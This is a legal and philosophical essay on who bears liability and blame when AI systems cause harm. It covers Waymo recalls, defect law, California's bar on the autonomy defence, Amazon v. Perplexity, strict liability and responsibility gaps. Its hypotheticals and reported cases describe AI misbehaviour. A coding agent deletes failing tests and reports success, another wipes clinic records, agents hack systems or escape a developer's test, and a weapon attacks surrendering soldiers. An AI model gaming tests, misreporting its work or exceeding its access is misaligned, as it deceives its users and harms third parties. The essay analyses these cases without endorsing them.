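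In the earlier filing, Waymo said that the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A car that doesn't recognise a row of cones lacks a skill. Driving through cones it has recognised to avoid something else looks more like a misgeneralised goal, because the car has the skill but the wrong priorities. This isn't proof of one, since Waymo's engineers may have set those priorities themselves. The June software was supposed to correct both failures and make cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

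After the spring incidents and a recall, Waymo could not plausibly argue that the kind of failure seen in the autumn was unforeseeable. It attributed the second recall to "unusual circumstances", according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Closures are a normal part of freeway driving, though each of these may well have had an unusual layout. In Waymo's favour, it had stopped freeway trips and changed the software before resuming them, and it reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. A court hearing an injury claim would want to know whether Waymo had tested the new software on closures unlike those that had exposed the problem, because otherwise the repair itself was vulnerable to distribution shift.

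Something similar may have happened with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the repair had worked, since most of the violations it knew about had happened after the repair.

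California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway trips an "imminent hazard" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a department spokesman who said the May incidents had already led to restrictions and corrective action. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo then paused freeway trips in its other markets too.

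Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. By that figure, its fleet would easily pass Geistfeld's test of being twice as safe as conventional cars. The department instead looked at a single condition in which the cars did badly, and a low average crash rate could not show that people working in that condition were safe. But if Waymo's cars are also safer than human drivers on open freeways, the restriction means some passengers will now make the same trips at greater risk.

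### What the vehicle regulator calls a defect

Waymo's recalls did not require proof that the company was careless or should have foreseen the incidents. A 1966 federal law requires manufacturers to notify owners of any safety defect, and since 1974 they have also had to repair it at their own expense. Waymo filed its recalls itself, but if a manufacturer refuses, the regulator can order a recall and ask a court to enforce the order.

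The leading definition comes from Leventhal (1975), in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, a federal appeals court decision about wheels that broke on pickup trucks. General Motors had fitted the wheels to about 200,000 trucks, and the government had statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures. General Motors replied that owners had overloaded the trucks, often with heavy campers.

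The trial judge had ruled that a large number of failures was a defect whatever the cause. General Motors wanted to count only failures in trucks loaded within its limits. Leventhal rejected both positions and held that a vehicle is defective if it is subject to "a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but failures from ordinary ageing and wear do not count. The government does not have to identify the engineering mistake, and for a part that should last as long as the vehicle, it does not have to show any cause. The manufacturer can still win by proving that the failures came from gross, unforeseeable abuse, and the court sent the case back for a trial on that point.

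The developer's third premise, that what nobody can foresee is not a defect, is therefore wrong in this area of law. A manufacturer may have to replace wheels that break even if it did not expect them to. Only the way people use the product has to be foreseeable. General Motors argued that large campers had suddenly become popular in the mid-1960s, in effect that the way people used its trucks had changed. The government pointed to a 1965 Chevrolet brochure that showed a pickup carrying a camper and towing a motorboat. General Motors' lawyer had also told officials that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion".

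The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987) explains that a "significant" number of failures means more than a trivial number and need not be a substantial percentage of the vehicles. Proving the failures can still be difficult. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988) contrasts broken wheels, which are themselves evidence of a defect, with circumstantial evidence that cars had performed badly. An AI failure usually resembles the second type, because no part breaks. Driving logs can provide some of the missing evidence by showing what a robotaxi detected and what it did next.

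Leventhal described the statute as a preventive measure that supplements claims for damages, so the same facts can justify a recall without entitling anyone to compensation. That makes sense when the aim is to prevent further accidents, because finding out who was at fault can take years.

### Whether recalls would suit general-purpose AI

A similar power over AI models would let a regulator act on a pattern of deleted files without first determining whether the behaviour emerged from training, or came from reward hacking or a misgeneralised goal. But "normal operation" is harder to define for a general-purpose model than for a truck, which carries loads on roads. The model writes software, discusses grief and plans holidays, and its developer cannot list everything that customers will ask of it. A definition that included every foreseeable use would cover nearly everything.

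Counting failures could also keep even the safest agent on the market permanently under recall. In the earlier invented example, an agent with a good safeguard still caused 100 serious failures in 100 million sessions a year, which would be enough for a recall if 100 counts as more than trivial. Vehicle law partly solves this problem because the statute covers only unreasonable risks, and Leventhal read it as allowing a "commonsense" balance between safety and cost. An AI regulator would need an equivalent threshold, perhaps based on how severe the failures are and how often rival products have them.

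The lack of a fixed domain is less of an obstacle if a regulator defines the domain by what an agent can do instead of what people ask it to do. California closed freeways to Waymo's cars until the company could show that it had corrected the problem, but let them stay on city streets. A regulator could likewise suspend a coding agent's power to delete files without approval, or its access to live databases, without restricting the rest of the product. This would work less well for a chatbot that flatters a distressed user, because the harm comes through conversation, which is the whole product.

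A recall also depends on reaching every copy. Waymo owned all 3,871 vehicles in its June recall and updated them in two weeks. A developer that runs its model on its own servers could act at least as quickly. The school-bus recall is a reason, though, to demand tests in new situations before accepting that a repair has worked. If customers have downloaded the weights, the developer can publish a warning and a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

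## The defence that the AI acted on its own

A regulator can order a recall without settling who caused the failures, but someone who claims compensation has to connect the harm to the defendant. A developer that raises the autonomy defence denies that connection. For example, the developer of the agent that deleted the tests would say that it only trained the agent, and that the agent's own decision to delete the files caused the two days of lost orders.

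### When a later act breaks the chain

The defence borrows from the law on intervening causes. Suppose a careless driver hits a pedestrian and breaks her leg. An old enemy of hers then happens to walk past and shoots her as she lies in the road. The driver is liable for the broken leg but probably not for the gunshot wound, even though she would not have been lying there without the collision. American courts call the shooting a superseding cause, because it was independent of the driver's carelessness and too extraordinary to be one of the risks that carelessness created.

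A later act generally does not protect a defendant whose conduct was careless because it risked that act. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), officers had taken young offenders to an island in Poole Harbour and allegedly gone to bed instead of watching them. Seven of the boys boarded a yacht at night and ran it into another yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable even though the boys had made their own decision, because the officers were there to prevent such behaviour.

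The argument that an AI agent broke the chain of causation is weaker than the same argument about those boys, who were at least people the yacht's owner could have sued. If a developer let its agent delete files without approval, a wrongful deletion is the very risk that made failing to require approval careless. The developer would have a stronger defence if the harm fell outside that risk, but this is the ordinary limit of proximate cause and applies whether or not the agent acted independently. Herbosch also rejects the claim that AI's unpredictability defeats causation.

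### California's ban on the defence

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from asserting that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (AGORA, *California AB 316*, 2025). Neither the developer nor the software firm could blame the agent for the deleted tests, though each could still argue that the other was at fault.

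Legislators acted before the defence had caused a problem. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had succeeded with it, and its example of a failed attempt came from Canada. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy required him to ask before the flight. When he sought the money, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02.

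The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) cited the boat-racing agent that went round in circles, and predicted that some AI systems would do things that nobody wanted and nobody could trace to a human design choice. The Children's Advocacy Institute, which co-sponsored the bill, argued in its *Request for Signature* (2025) that a victim who can blame only the AI gets nothing, because an AI has no bank account and no insurance. The institute also expected that banning the defence would save years of motions and appeals over an undecided question.

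Technology trade groups opposed the bill. Chamber of Progress objected that the bill limited what defendants could argue before anyone had worked out when plaintiffs could sue. TechNet said the bill would amount to strict liability because it would remove arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. The Assembly committee replied that the bill removed one theoretical defence and left the grounds for liability unchanged.

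TechNet made a better, narrower objection with the California Chamber of Commerce. They feared that judges might exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even if it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or another party's fault. The Senate committee answered that claimants would still have to prove their whole case and defendants could still rebut it. Subdivision (c) of the enacted law nevertheless preserves evidence on those three subjects. According to the Children's Advocacy Institute, amendments in the Senate ended the opposition, and the Legislature passed the bill unanimously.

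For the deleted tests, subdivision (c) leaves the developer plenty to argue:

- **Causation.** The software firm was in a hurry and would have installed the faulty version even if the agent had reported the failing tests.
- **Foreseeability.** No competent developer would have expected an agent to do this kind of thing.
- **Comparative fault.** The software firm gave the agent access to the test files and did not read its changes, so it should bear part of the loss.

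### Autonomy under another name

The second of these arguments could bring back the banned defence. The Assembly committee quoted an earlier analysis in which defendants might argue that an AI "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". But that analysis described a draft of the bill without subdivision (c). Courts normally follow the enacted text over a committee's description of a draft, so a developer in California can probably still argue that its AI's behaviour was unforeseeable.

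The argument would be harder to win as a claim about foreseeability. The autonomy defence requires only that nobody told the AI to do what it did, which is true of nearly every failure in a trained model. Foreseeability depends on what competent testing and published research would have revealed, and by mid-2025 both would have shown that coding agents tamper with tests. Foreseeability also matters less if the claimant sues over a defective design instead of negligence, because under *Barker*, California jurors judge the design with hindsight.

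The wording of subdivision (c) could cause confusion about who must prove causation and foreseeability. In a negligence case the claimant has to prove both, but the subdivision describes evidence about them as part of an "affirmative defense", which a defendant normally has to prove. The Senate committee said that claimants must still establish every element, which suggests that legislators did not mean to change this.

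Claimants have begun to cite the section, so judges will have to decide which arguments it bars. One workable test is whether the maker of an ordinary machine could make the same argument. Under this test, an AI developer could argue that no engineer knew the system would fail, just as a boiler maker may argue that no engineer knew the metal would crack, but the developer would be barred from arguing that the system acted on its own.

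A model bill for other states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, would go further and also rule out the defence that the AI seemed to have intentions of its own. It would void contracts that shift a leading developer's liability onto business customers. But the developer would not be responsible as manufacturer if someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably, so the parties could still dispute whether an alteration was foreseeable.

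### Which person acted

A federal appeals court took a similar view of AI agents in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an AI assistant that can shop for users. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, but Perplexity kept letting customers use it there without identifying it to Amazon. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation.

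A district judge ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August 2026. The judges wrote that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They therefore asked which person had accessed Amazon's computers, and concluded that it was the customer. They also worried that Amazon's theory could make criminals of ordinary people who use shopping agents. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

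The ruling undermines the idea of an AI as a separate wrongdoer, but it helps claimants only to a limited extent. It concerned only a preliminary injunction, and the judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does. It also let the company that supplied the agent avoid responsibility by attributing the agent's actions to the user. That seems fair when a user asks for toilet paper and the agent buys it. It seems less fair to the software firm, which asked its agent to make the tests pass, not to delete any.

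The technical facts do not settle which person acted. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's description of how the assistant sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Another court could conclude from the same facts that Perplexity controlled each step. Eric Goldman, a law professor, comments below McCarthy's post that a provider which does enough to help its users may become the legally relevant actor. He adds that the court did not explain how much help is enough.

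This approach is hardest to apply when there is no customer. In *Ninth Circuit*, Masnick (2026) compares the ruling with the case of Robert Morris, who in 1988 released a self-copying program that disabled parts of the early internet. A court convicted Morris under the same hacking law, since he had written and released the program and nobody else was involved. If an agent breaks out of its developer's own test, the developer is likewise the only possible offender. But Masnick notes that the law requires intentional access, and no human decided to break in. Calling the agent a tool means that the machine cannot be the offender, but it does not show that any person committed the offence. Civil claims for negligence or a defective product avoid this problem because they do not require intent.

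### Liability without a finding of defect

Some lawyers would stop asking whether a failure was a defect or emergent misbehaviour. For certain activities, American law already holds people liable regardless of how careful they were. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) gives the example of blasting with dynamite. Tunnelling and mining require it, but even a careful crew cannot be sure where all the debris will land, so whoever does the blasting pays for the damage.

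Porcaro argues that developers describe advanced AI in much the same terms. They say that their models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and that no safeguard is perfect. If some risk remains no matter how careful everyone is, a court doesn't need to study the latest research to decide what a careful developer would have done. Porcaro would let the victim recover the full loss from either the company that hosts the model or the person using it.

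Gabriel Weil, another law professor, made the best-known version of the proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposes that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous, and he also proposes compulsory insurance and a new use of punitive damages.

The third Restatement of Torts sets two conditions for this kind of liability. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Foreseeability therefore remains part of the test, but only for the activity as a whole. A developer whose own safety reports warn that its models could cause serious harm would struggle to deny that the risk was foreseeable.

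The doctrine's other requirements are harder to meet. Porcaro admits that courts have traditionally applied it to injuries and property damage, not to stolen data or financial losses, so the customer with the broken ordering system would probably get nothing. Ordinary coding agents are also now in common use, and the doctrine fits best where a few companies test their most powerful models on tasks such as hacking.

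### Employees, dogs and agents without intentions

An employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. The Assembly committee wondered whether the owner of a rogue AI might argue that the AI had acted outside the scope of its duties. That argument would be weak in the case of the deleted tests. An agent that deletes tests to get a clean report is still doing its assigned job, though badly, and courts often hold employers liable for acts they had forbidden if the employee was trying to do the assigned job.

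The comparison with employment has two weaknesses. First, it makes a stronger case against the software firm, which assigned the work, than against the developer, which trained the agent but did not direct it that day. Second, an employer is normally liable only if the employee has committed a legal wrong. An AI agent has no legal duties to break, so a court would have to ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been liable.

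*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, proposes judging an AI program's conduct by objective standards, such as reasonableness, and holding the people and companies behind it responsible. Fraud, defamation and several other wrongs can depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. If AI programs have no intentions, a company could escape such claims by having an AI produce the statements. The paper's guiding principle is that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI in place of a person. If a human programmer had deleted the tests and reported success, the software firm could not have excused itself by telling its customer that the programmer was unpredictable.

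Animal law has a separate rule for unpredictable behaviour. At common law, the keeper of a tiger is strictly liable for the injuries it inflicts, because everyone knows that tigers are dangerous. The owner of a dog is strictly liable only after learning that the dog has a dangerous tendency. A coding agent that users have publicly caught deleting tests is like a dog with a history of biting. California goes further and makes owners liable for dog bites even if they had no warning.

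The Children's Advocacy Institute also compared AI to a dog, writing that a "negligent owner of a dangerous dog" cannot shift the blame to the dog. The word "negligent" is important because section 1714.46 stops defendants from blaming the AI but does not make them liable without fault or some other ground for liability. The analogy also doesn't show who the owner is, since a dog usually has one keeper, while an AI agent has both a developer that shaped its behaviour and a deployer that decided where to use it.

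### Proposals in Congress

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration embraced lawsuits in October 2026 as a way to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that experts doubt whether existing American law covers rogue agents. If it does not, neither regulation nor liability would deter failures by such agents.

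The AI LEAD Act is the oldest of the main federal proposals. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them under federal law, according to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. The Drug & Device Law Blog (2025) lists four grounds: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability, which still requires the product to be in a defective, unreasonably dangerous condition. The bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, so claimants could not directly argue that a misbehaving model had departed from its specification. As of April 2026 it was in committee with no vote scheduled, according to ModernAction's *AI LEAD Act*.

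Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act after a series of hacks by AI agents, as Graham (2026) reported on 1 October 2026 in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. It would amend the hacking law to cover operators who know that their agents will recklessly cause damage. Developers would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack, as 葉 (2026) explains in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. This would largely close the gap left by the requirement of intent, but the phrase "should have known" would prolong the dispute about foresight.

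Two other proposals are only drafts. The Trump America AI Act, which Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026, would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm their agents cause, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (7 October 2026).

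At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports. Neither Senate bill would hold developers liable without proof of a defect or fault. No floor vote has been reported on any of these proposals, and any that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse unless a member reintroduces it.

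### Objections to strict liability

TechNet warned that companies would invest less if they were liable for every action of an AI. The Senate committee answered that immunity makes injured people bear losses they did not cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that each session with an agent brings $1 of benefit, of which the developer keeps 10 cents as profit, and causes 20 cents of expected harm. A developer that had to pay for the harm would lose 10 cents on every session and might withdraw a useful product. But if the other 90 cents of benefit go to its customers, it can raise the price by 10 cents or more and keep offering the product. The objection is therefore strong only when much of the benefit goes to people who are not paying, as with a free model that helps medical researchers.

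California's definition of "artificial intelligence" is so broad that it could include a spam filter. That breadth is harmless in a statute that removes one bad argument, but it would be absurd in one that imposes strict liability. A legislature could limit strict liability to the most capable models, or to particular abilities such as hacking. Existing doctrine also limits strict liability to the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. If a truck carrying dynamite runs over a pedestrian without exploding, the victim must prove negligence. Likewise, a developer would not be strictly liable if an employee tripped over a cable in its data centre.

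**Insurance.** Liability cannot deter a developer from risking a loss larger than everything it owns. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so its expected cost is $1 million a year. It has almost no financial reason to spend $50 million a year to remove the danger. An insurer would also struggle to set a premium for a catastrophe that has never happened.

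This is why Weil proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. If the developer has one such accident a year on average, adding $99 million to each award would make up the difference. The US Supreme Court may not allow this, since it has held that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, which may be little for a small accident. A shared fund is more practical. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and contribute to a common pool after a serious accident, in return for a cap on their liability. But a cap leaves victims or the government to bear some of the loss from a catastrophe.

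If a claimant can win without showing why an agent deleted the tests, the trial may never produce an explanation that other developers could learn from. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes the opposite approach, in which companies get immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have offered weaker protection by presuming that a developer was not liable if an approved private body had certified its model.

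Immunity may make companies more open, but it leaves the people they harm without compensation. Strict liability gives developers a reason to investigate, as Justice Pashman argued about asbestos. It also weakens the incentive to avoid testing, which worries Rane, because victims would not have to prove what the developer knew. But developers might not publish what they found, and punitive damages for concealed dangers could make them reluctant to look. A legislature could reduce both problems by requiring developers to report serious failures and exempting those that report promptly from punitive damages, while still making them compensate the people they harmed.

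## Moral blame for behaviour nobody intended

Making a developer pay for harm does not show that anyone there deserves blame. The fourth premise of the developer's defence, that no one is to blame where there is neither defect nor fault, is a moral claim that philosophers were debating long before the chatbot lawsuits. They call it a **responsibility gap** when an AI system causes harm and its autonomy makes it unfair to blame anyone.

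### Control and knowledge

*Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) sets out two widely accepted conditions for blaming a person who caused harm. The person must have had some control over whether the harm happened, and they must have known, or should have known, that their actions could cause it.

Philosophers disagree about what control requires. If it required intending to cause the harm, almost every careless person would escape blame. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza require only that people act from a decision-making process that is their own and responds to moral reasons. A manager who decides whether to release a model can easily meet that standard.

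Most disputes about AI concern the words "should have known". This test resembles legal foreseeability, but a court asks what a competent developer would have anticipated, while moral blame depends more on the particular person. A junior engineer who had only a week to check a model may fall short of the legal standard and still deserve little blame.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that learning machines leave nobody who meets these conditions. The argument has five premises:

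1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not sufficiently control.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator how the machine will behave, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer answers for departures from the manual.
3. The manufacturer of a learning machine loses control, because the machine changes its own behaviour as it works.
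4. The operator does not gain control, because the machine may be too fast to supervise or have better information than the operator.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted that wait, because the lift had adjusted its own settings.

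The first premise is plausible, but it leaves open whether people must control the particular event or only the risk of such events. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer can predict statistically, for example, that 97% of lifts will work almost perfectly, but he dismisses such predictions because they do not guarantee error-free operation. Blame does not require that degree of certainty. A driver who speeds through a village cannot predict which pedestrian will step out, but still deserves blame for taking the risk. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without properly advertising its dangers. That exception applies to many AI failures, because developers choose to sell each system they release.

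Another of Matthias's examples supports the opposite conclusion. A program looks for lung cancer in biopsy images where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made it err towards false alarms rather than missed tumours, and Matthias infers that they did the best they could. Perhaps they did, but they also decided which kind of mistake patients would suffer, so they controlled the pattern of errors even though they could not predict individual diagnoses.

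The third premise fits a machine that keeps learning while in use better than it fits a typical coding agent, whose weights stay the same between updates, so the developer can test the exact model it sells. The fifth premise may explain why society accepts learning machines in general, but nobody has to release a particular version before testing it.

### The weapon that chose its target

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It had detected their surrender, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

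Sparrow considers whether to blame the programmers, the commander or the machine itself. The programmers are responsible if they were negligent, but not if they disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or if it has learned so much from experience that its choices no longer reflect theirs. The commander could be held responsible, as an officer is for artillery shells that land in the wrong place, but this becomes less fair the more the weapon chooses its own targets. The machine cannot be blamed either, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to bear responsibility themselves.

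Sparrow concludes that using these weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths. This is a problem for a developer that wants to use the gap as a defence. If nobody could answer for what a product does, that is a reason not to release it, and others can criticise the decision to release it anyway.

### Three developers

Suppose that coding agents from three companies each cause a clinic to lose its appointment records, and patients miss treatment. To leave teamwork aside for now, suppose also that each company has one founder who makes every decision.

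- **Alder ignored a warning.** A tester saw the agent wipe a practice database and told the founder, who released it anyway to meet a deadline.
- **Birch never looked.** An afternoon of trials would have revealed the same problem, but the founder ran none and did not know about it.
- **Cedar looked carefully and was surprised.** The founder ran thousands of trials, hired outside testers and made the agent ask before deleting anything. At the clinic, the agent changed a clock setting, and a separate program then deleted every appointment as out of date. Nobody had reported anything like it.

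Alder's founder deserves blame on any ordinary view, because the founder knew about the danger and could have delayed deployment. Goetze doubts that anyone is usually to blame when an autonomous system does harm, but allows for blame in cases like this one, where a leader insists on deploying an unreliable system despite warnings from technical staff.

### Ignorance that someone could have avoided

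Birch's founder did not know about the danger. Holly Smith's article *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) describes a doctor who means well but blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. The doctor would have known better after reading the latest issue of a medical journal. When philosophers look for the fault in an earlier choice, such as not reading the journal, they call it **tracing**. For Birch, the earlier choice was to skip the trials. Smith also asked whether such a doctor is to blame for the blindness or only for not reading the journal.

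Gideon Rosen objected in the early 2000s that the earlier choice may have been innocent too. Perhaps the founder sincerely believed that trials were unnecessary. That belief is also a kind of ignorance, so the founder is to blame for acting on it only if it resulted from a still earlier fault. The same reasoning applies to each earlier fault until we reach one the founder knew was wrong. Outsiders can rarely identify such a moment, so Rosen concluded that they should seldom be confident that anyone deserves blame. Michael Zimmerman also holds that blame requires an earlier act that the person knew was wrong.

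This standard favours people who never have doubts. A founder who briefly worried about the missing trials and dismissed the thought could be to blame, while one who never thought about customers could not. George Sher avoids this result by allowing blame for ignorance that comes from a person's own attitudes and habits, even if the person was never aware of doing wrong. Rosen's search should also be short in this case, because people who sell software know they are supposed to test it, so a founder who skipped the trials probably knew this was a shortcut.

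Manuel Vargas raised a different doubt in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005). A fifteen-year-old decides to become more of a jerk because jerks seem popular. Years later, as a manager, he lays people off cruelly without noticing his cruelty. He seems to deserve blame, but he could not have foreseen the layoffs at fifteen, so tracing the fault back to that decision does not explain why. Similarly, if Birch's founder learned to rush products out while making photo filters, that old habit is a poor reason to blame the founder for a clinic's lost records. The decision to sell an untested agent that can reach live databases is a much better reason, because the danger was foreseeable by then.

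### Whether the careful developer leaves a gap

Tracing reveals no earlier fault at Cedar, so Cedar is the most likely of the three to leave a responsibility gap. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that technology creates no such gap and treats responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. This view is plausible for practices such as demanding an explanation, but it doesn't make blaming Cedar's founder fair.

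Königs (2022) argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that a responsibility gap could arise only where everyone took due care. An engineer who releases an unpredictable vehicle without trying to reduce its risks is negligent, and the vehicle's autonomy is no excuse. But people who take due care with an ordinary machine are not to blame for accidents either. Those who believe in the gap need an example of conduct that would deserve blame if a conventional machine did the damage but not if an autonomous one did, and Königs finds that they have not given one.

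Cedar does not seem to be such an example. If a conventional program had passed the same trials and then failed in an equally surprising way, its maker would be just as blameless. Learning systems may make blameless accidents more common, because the same amount of testing leaves more surprises. A founder who knows this also has to decide whether to use the agent in a clinic at all.

Königs also doubts that a gap would do much harm. Some philosophers fear that developers will stop taking care if nobody can justly blame them, make them compensate victims or punish them. Königs answers that careless developers can still face all three, because the gap covers only developers who took care. He replies to Sparrow that an army could spare civilians, keep unintended harm proportionate and use the least harmful means available even if nobody were responsible for the deaths. He adds that saving lives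 matters more than expressing respect for the enemy. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) goes further and welcomes some gaps, because they can relieve people of the burden of choosing between terrible options.

The reply about incentives works only if outsiders can distinguish Cedar from Birch. If they cannot, Birch's founder can also claim to have been surprised, and careful testing no longer protects anyone's reputation.

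### Answering for harm without being at fault

The clinic's patients may want an apology and an explanation even if Cedar did nothing wrong. Goetze argues that the people who develop such a system owe patients an apology as well as an explanation. If a child angrily pours gravy into a cousin's lap at dinner, the parents should apologise and help clean up, although they did not pour it. It would be odd for them only to scold the child, as a stranger at the next table might.

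Goetze uses **moral entanglement** to explain why AI developers have responsibilities after an accident even if they do not deserve blame. Moral entanglement arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another being's behaviour begins. Developers choose the data and the reward and decide when training is finished, so their purposes are mixed into what the system does. If an accident happens, they should help the people it harmed, explain what happened and change the system.

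Goetze also says the duty is stronger when the connection is more central to a person's identity. Taken literally, this means an engineer who regards the work as just a job owes the patients less than a devoted colleague does. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* gives a similar duty a firmer basis. Kiener argues that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if they met the obligation. Kiener uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver can honestly say he did his best, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him.

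The views give different verdicts on the three founders:

| View | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's tracing | To blame | To blame for not looking, perhaps also for the harm | Not to blame |
| Rosen | To blame if the founder knew the release was wrong | To blame only if the founder knew that skipping trials was wrong | Not to blame |
| Königs | To blame | To blame | Not to blame |
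| Kiener | Must answer to the patients | Must answer to the patients | Must answer to the patients |

They disagree about blame mainly over Birch. Having to answer for a failure does not replace blame for it, and Alder's founder owes the patients an admission of wrongdoing as well as an explanation. A company could exploit the difference by "taking responsibility" in a press release that admits no wrongdoing. Patients can reasonably judge such a statement by what comes with it, such as compensation or a repaired product.

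### When only one careless developer causes harm

Suppose a fourth developer, Elm, was as careless as Birch and sold an agent with the same flaw. Elm's agent also wiped a clinic's records, but that clinic happened to have a backup and no patient missed treatment. Most people would be angrier with Birch, yet the founders made the same choice, and neither controlled whether the clinic kept a backup. This is the problem of **moral luck**, which Williams and Thomas Nagel made well known. People seem to deserve blame for results that depend partly on chance, which is hard to reconcile with the control condition.

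Zimmerman answers that Birch's founder is to blame for more things than Elm's but is not more to blame. Both showed the same disregard for other people, but only Birch's founder has injured patients to compensate. This seems right. People are also angrier at Birch because the injuries made its carelessness public, while Elm's may never come to light.

Luck matters less as a product spreads. Suppose the flaw causes serious harm in 1 session in 100,000. A developer whose customers run 1,000 sessions has a 99% chance of hurting nobody, but with a million sessions that chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. A large developer therefore cannot blame bad luck when somebody gets hurt, although the particular clinic was unlucky.

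Luck also affects the comparison between Alder and Birch. If Alder's tester had been ill that week, Alder's founder would have had no warning to ignore. Birch's founder might well have ignored a warning too, if there had been one. Excusing Birch just because nobody there could have warned its founder would be too generous.

### Engineers, managers, customers and rivals

Real developers employ many people, and each may have contributed only a little to the harm. This can make blame hard to assign even when everyone agrees that something went wrong. Philosophers call this the **problem of many hands**. Königs sets it aside because it is not unique to AI.

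Suppose three reviewers check a model independently and each catches 90% of dangerous flaws. Together they miss 1 in 1,000. If one reviewer relaxes and catches only half, they miss 1 in 200, which may seem tolerable. If all three relax this much because each relies on the others, they miss 1 in 8. Each reviewer's lapse looked small, but together they let through 125 times as many dangerous flaws. They all deserve some blame, and so does a manager who knew they were relying on one another and did nothing.

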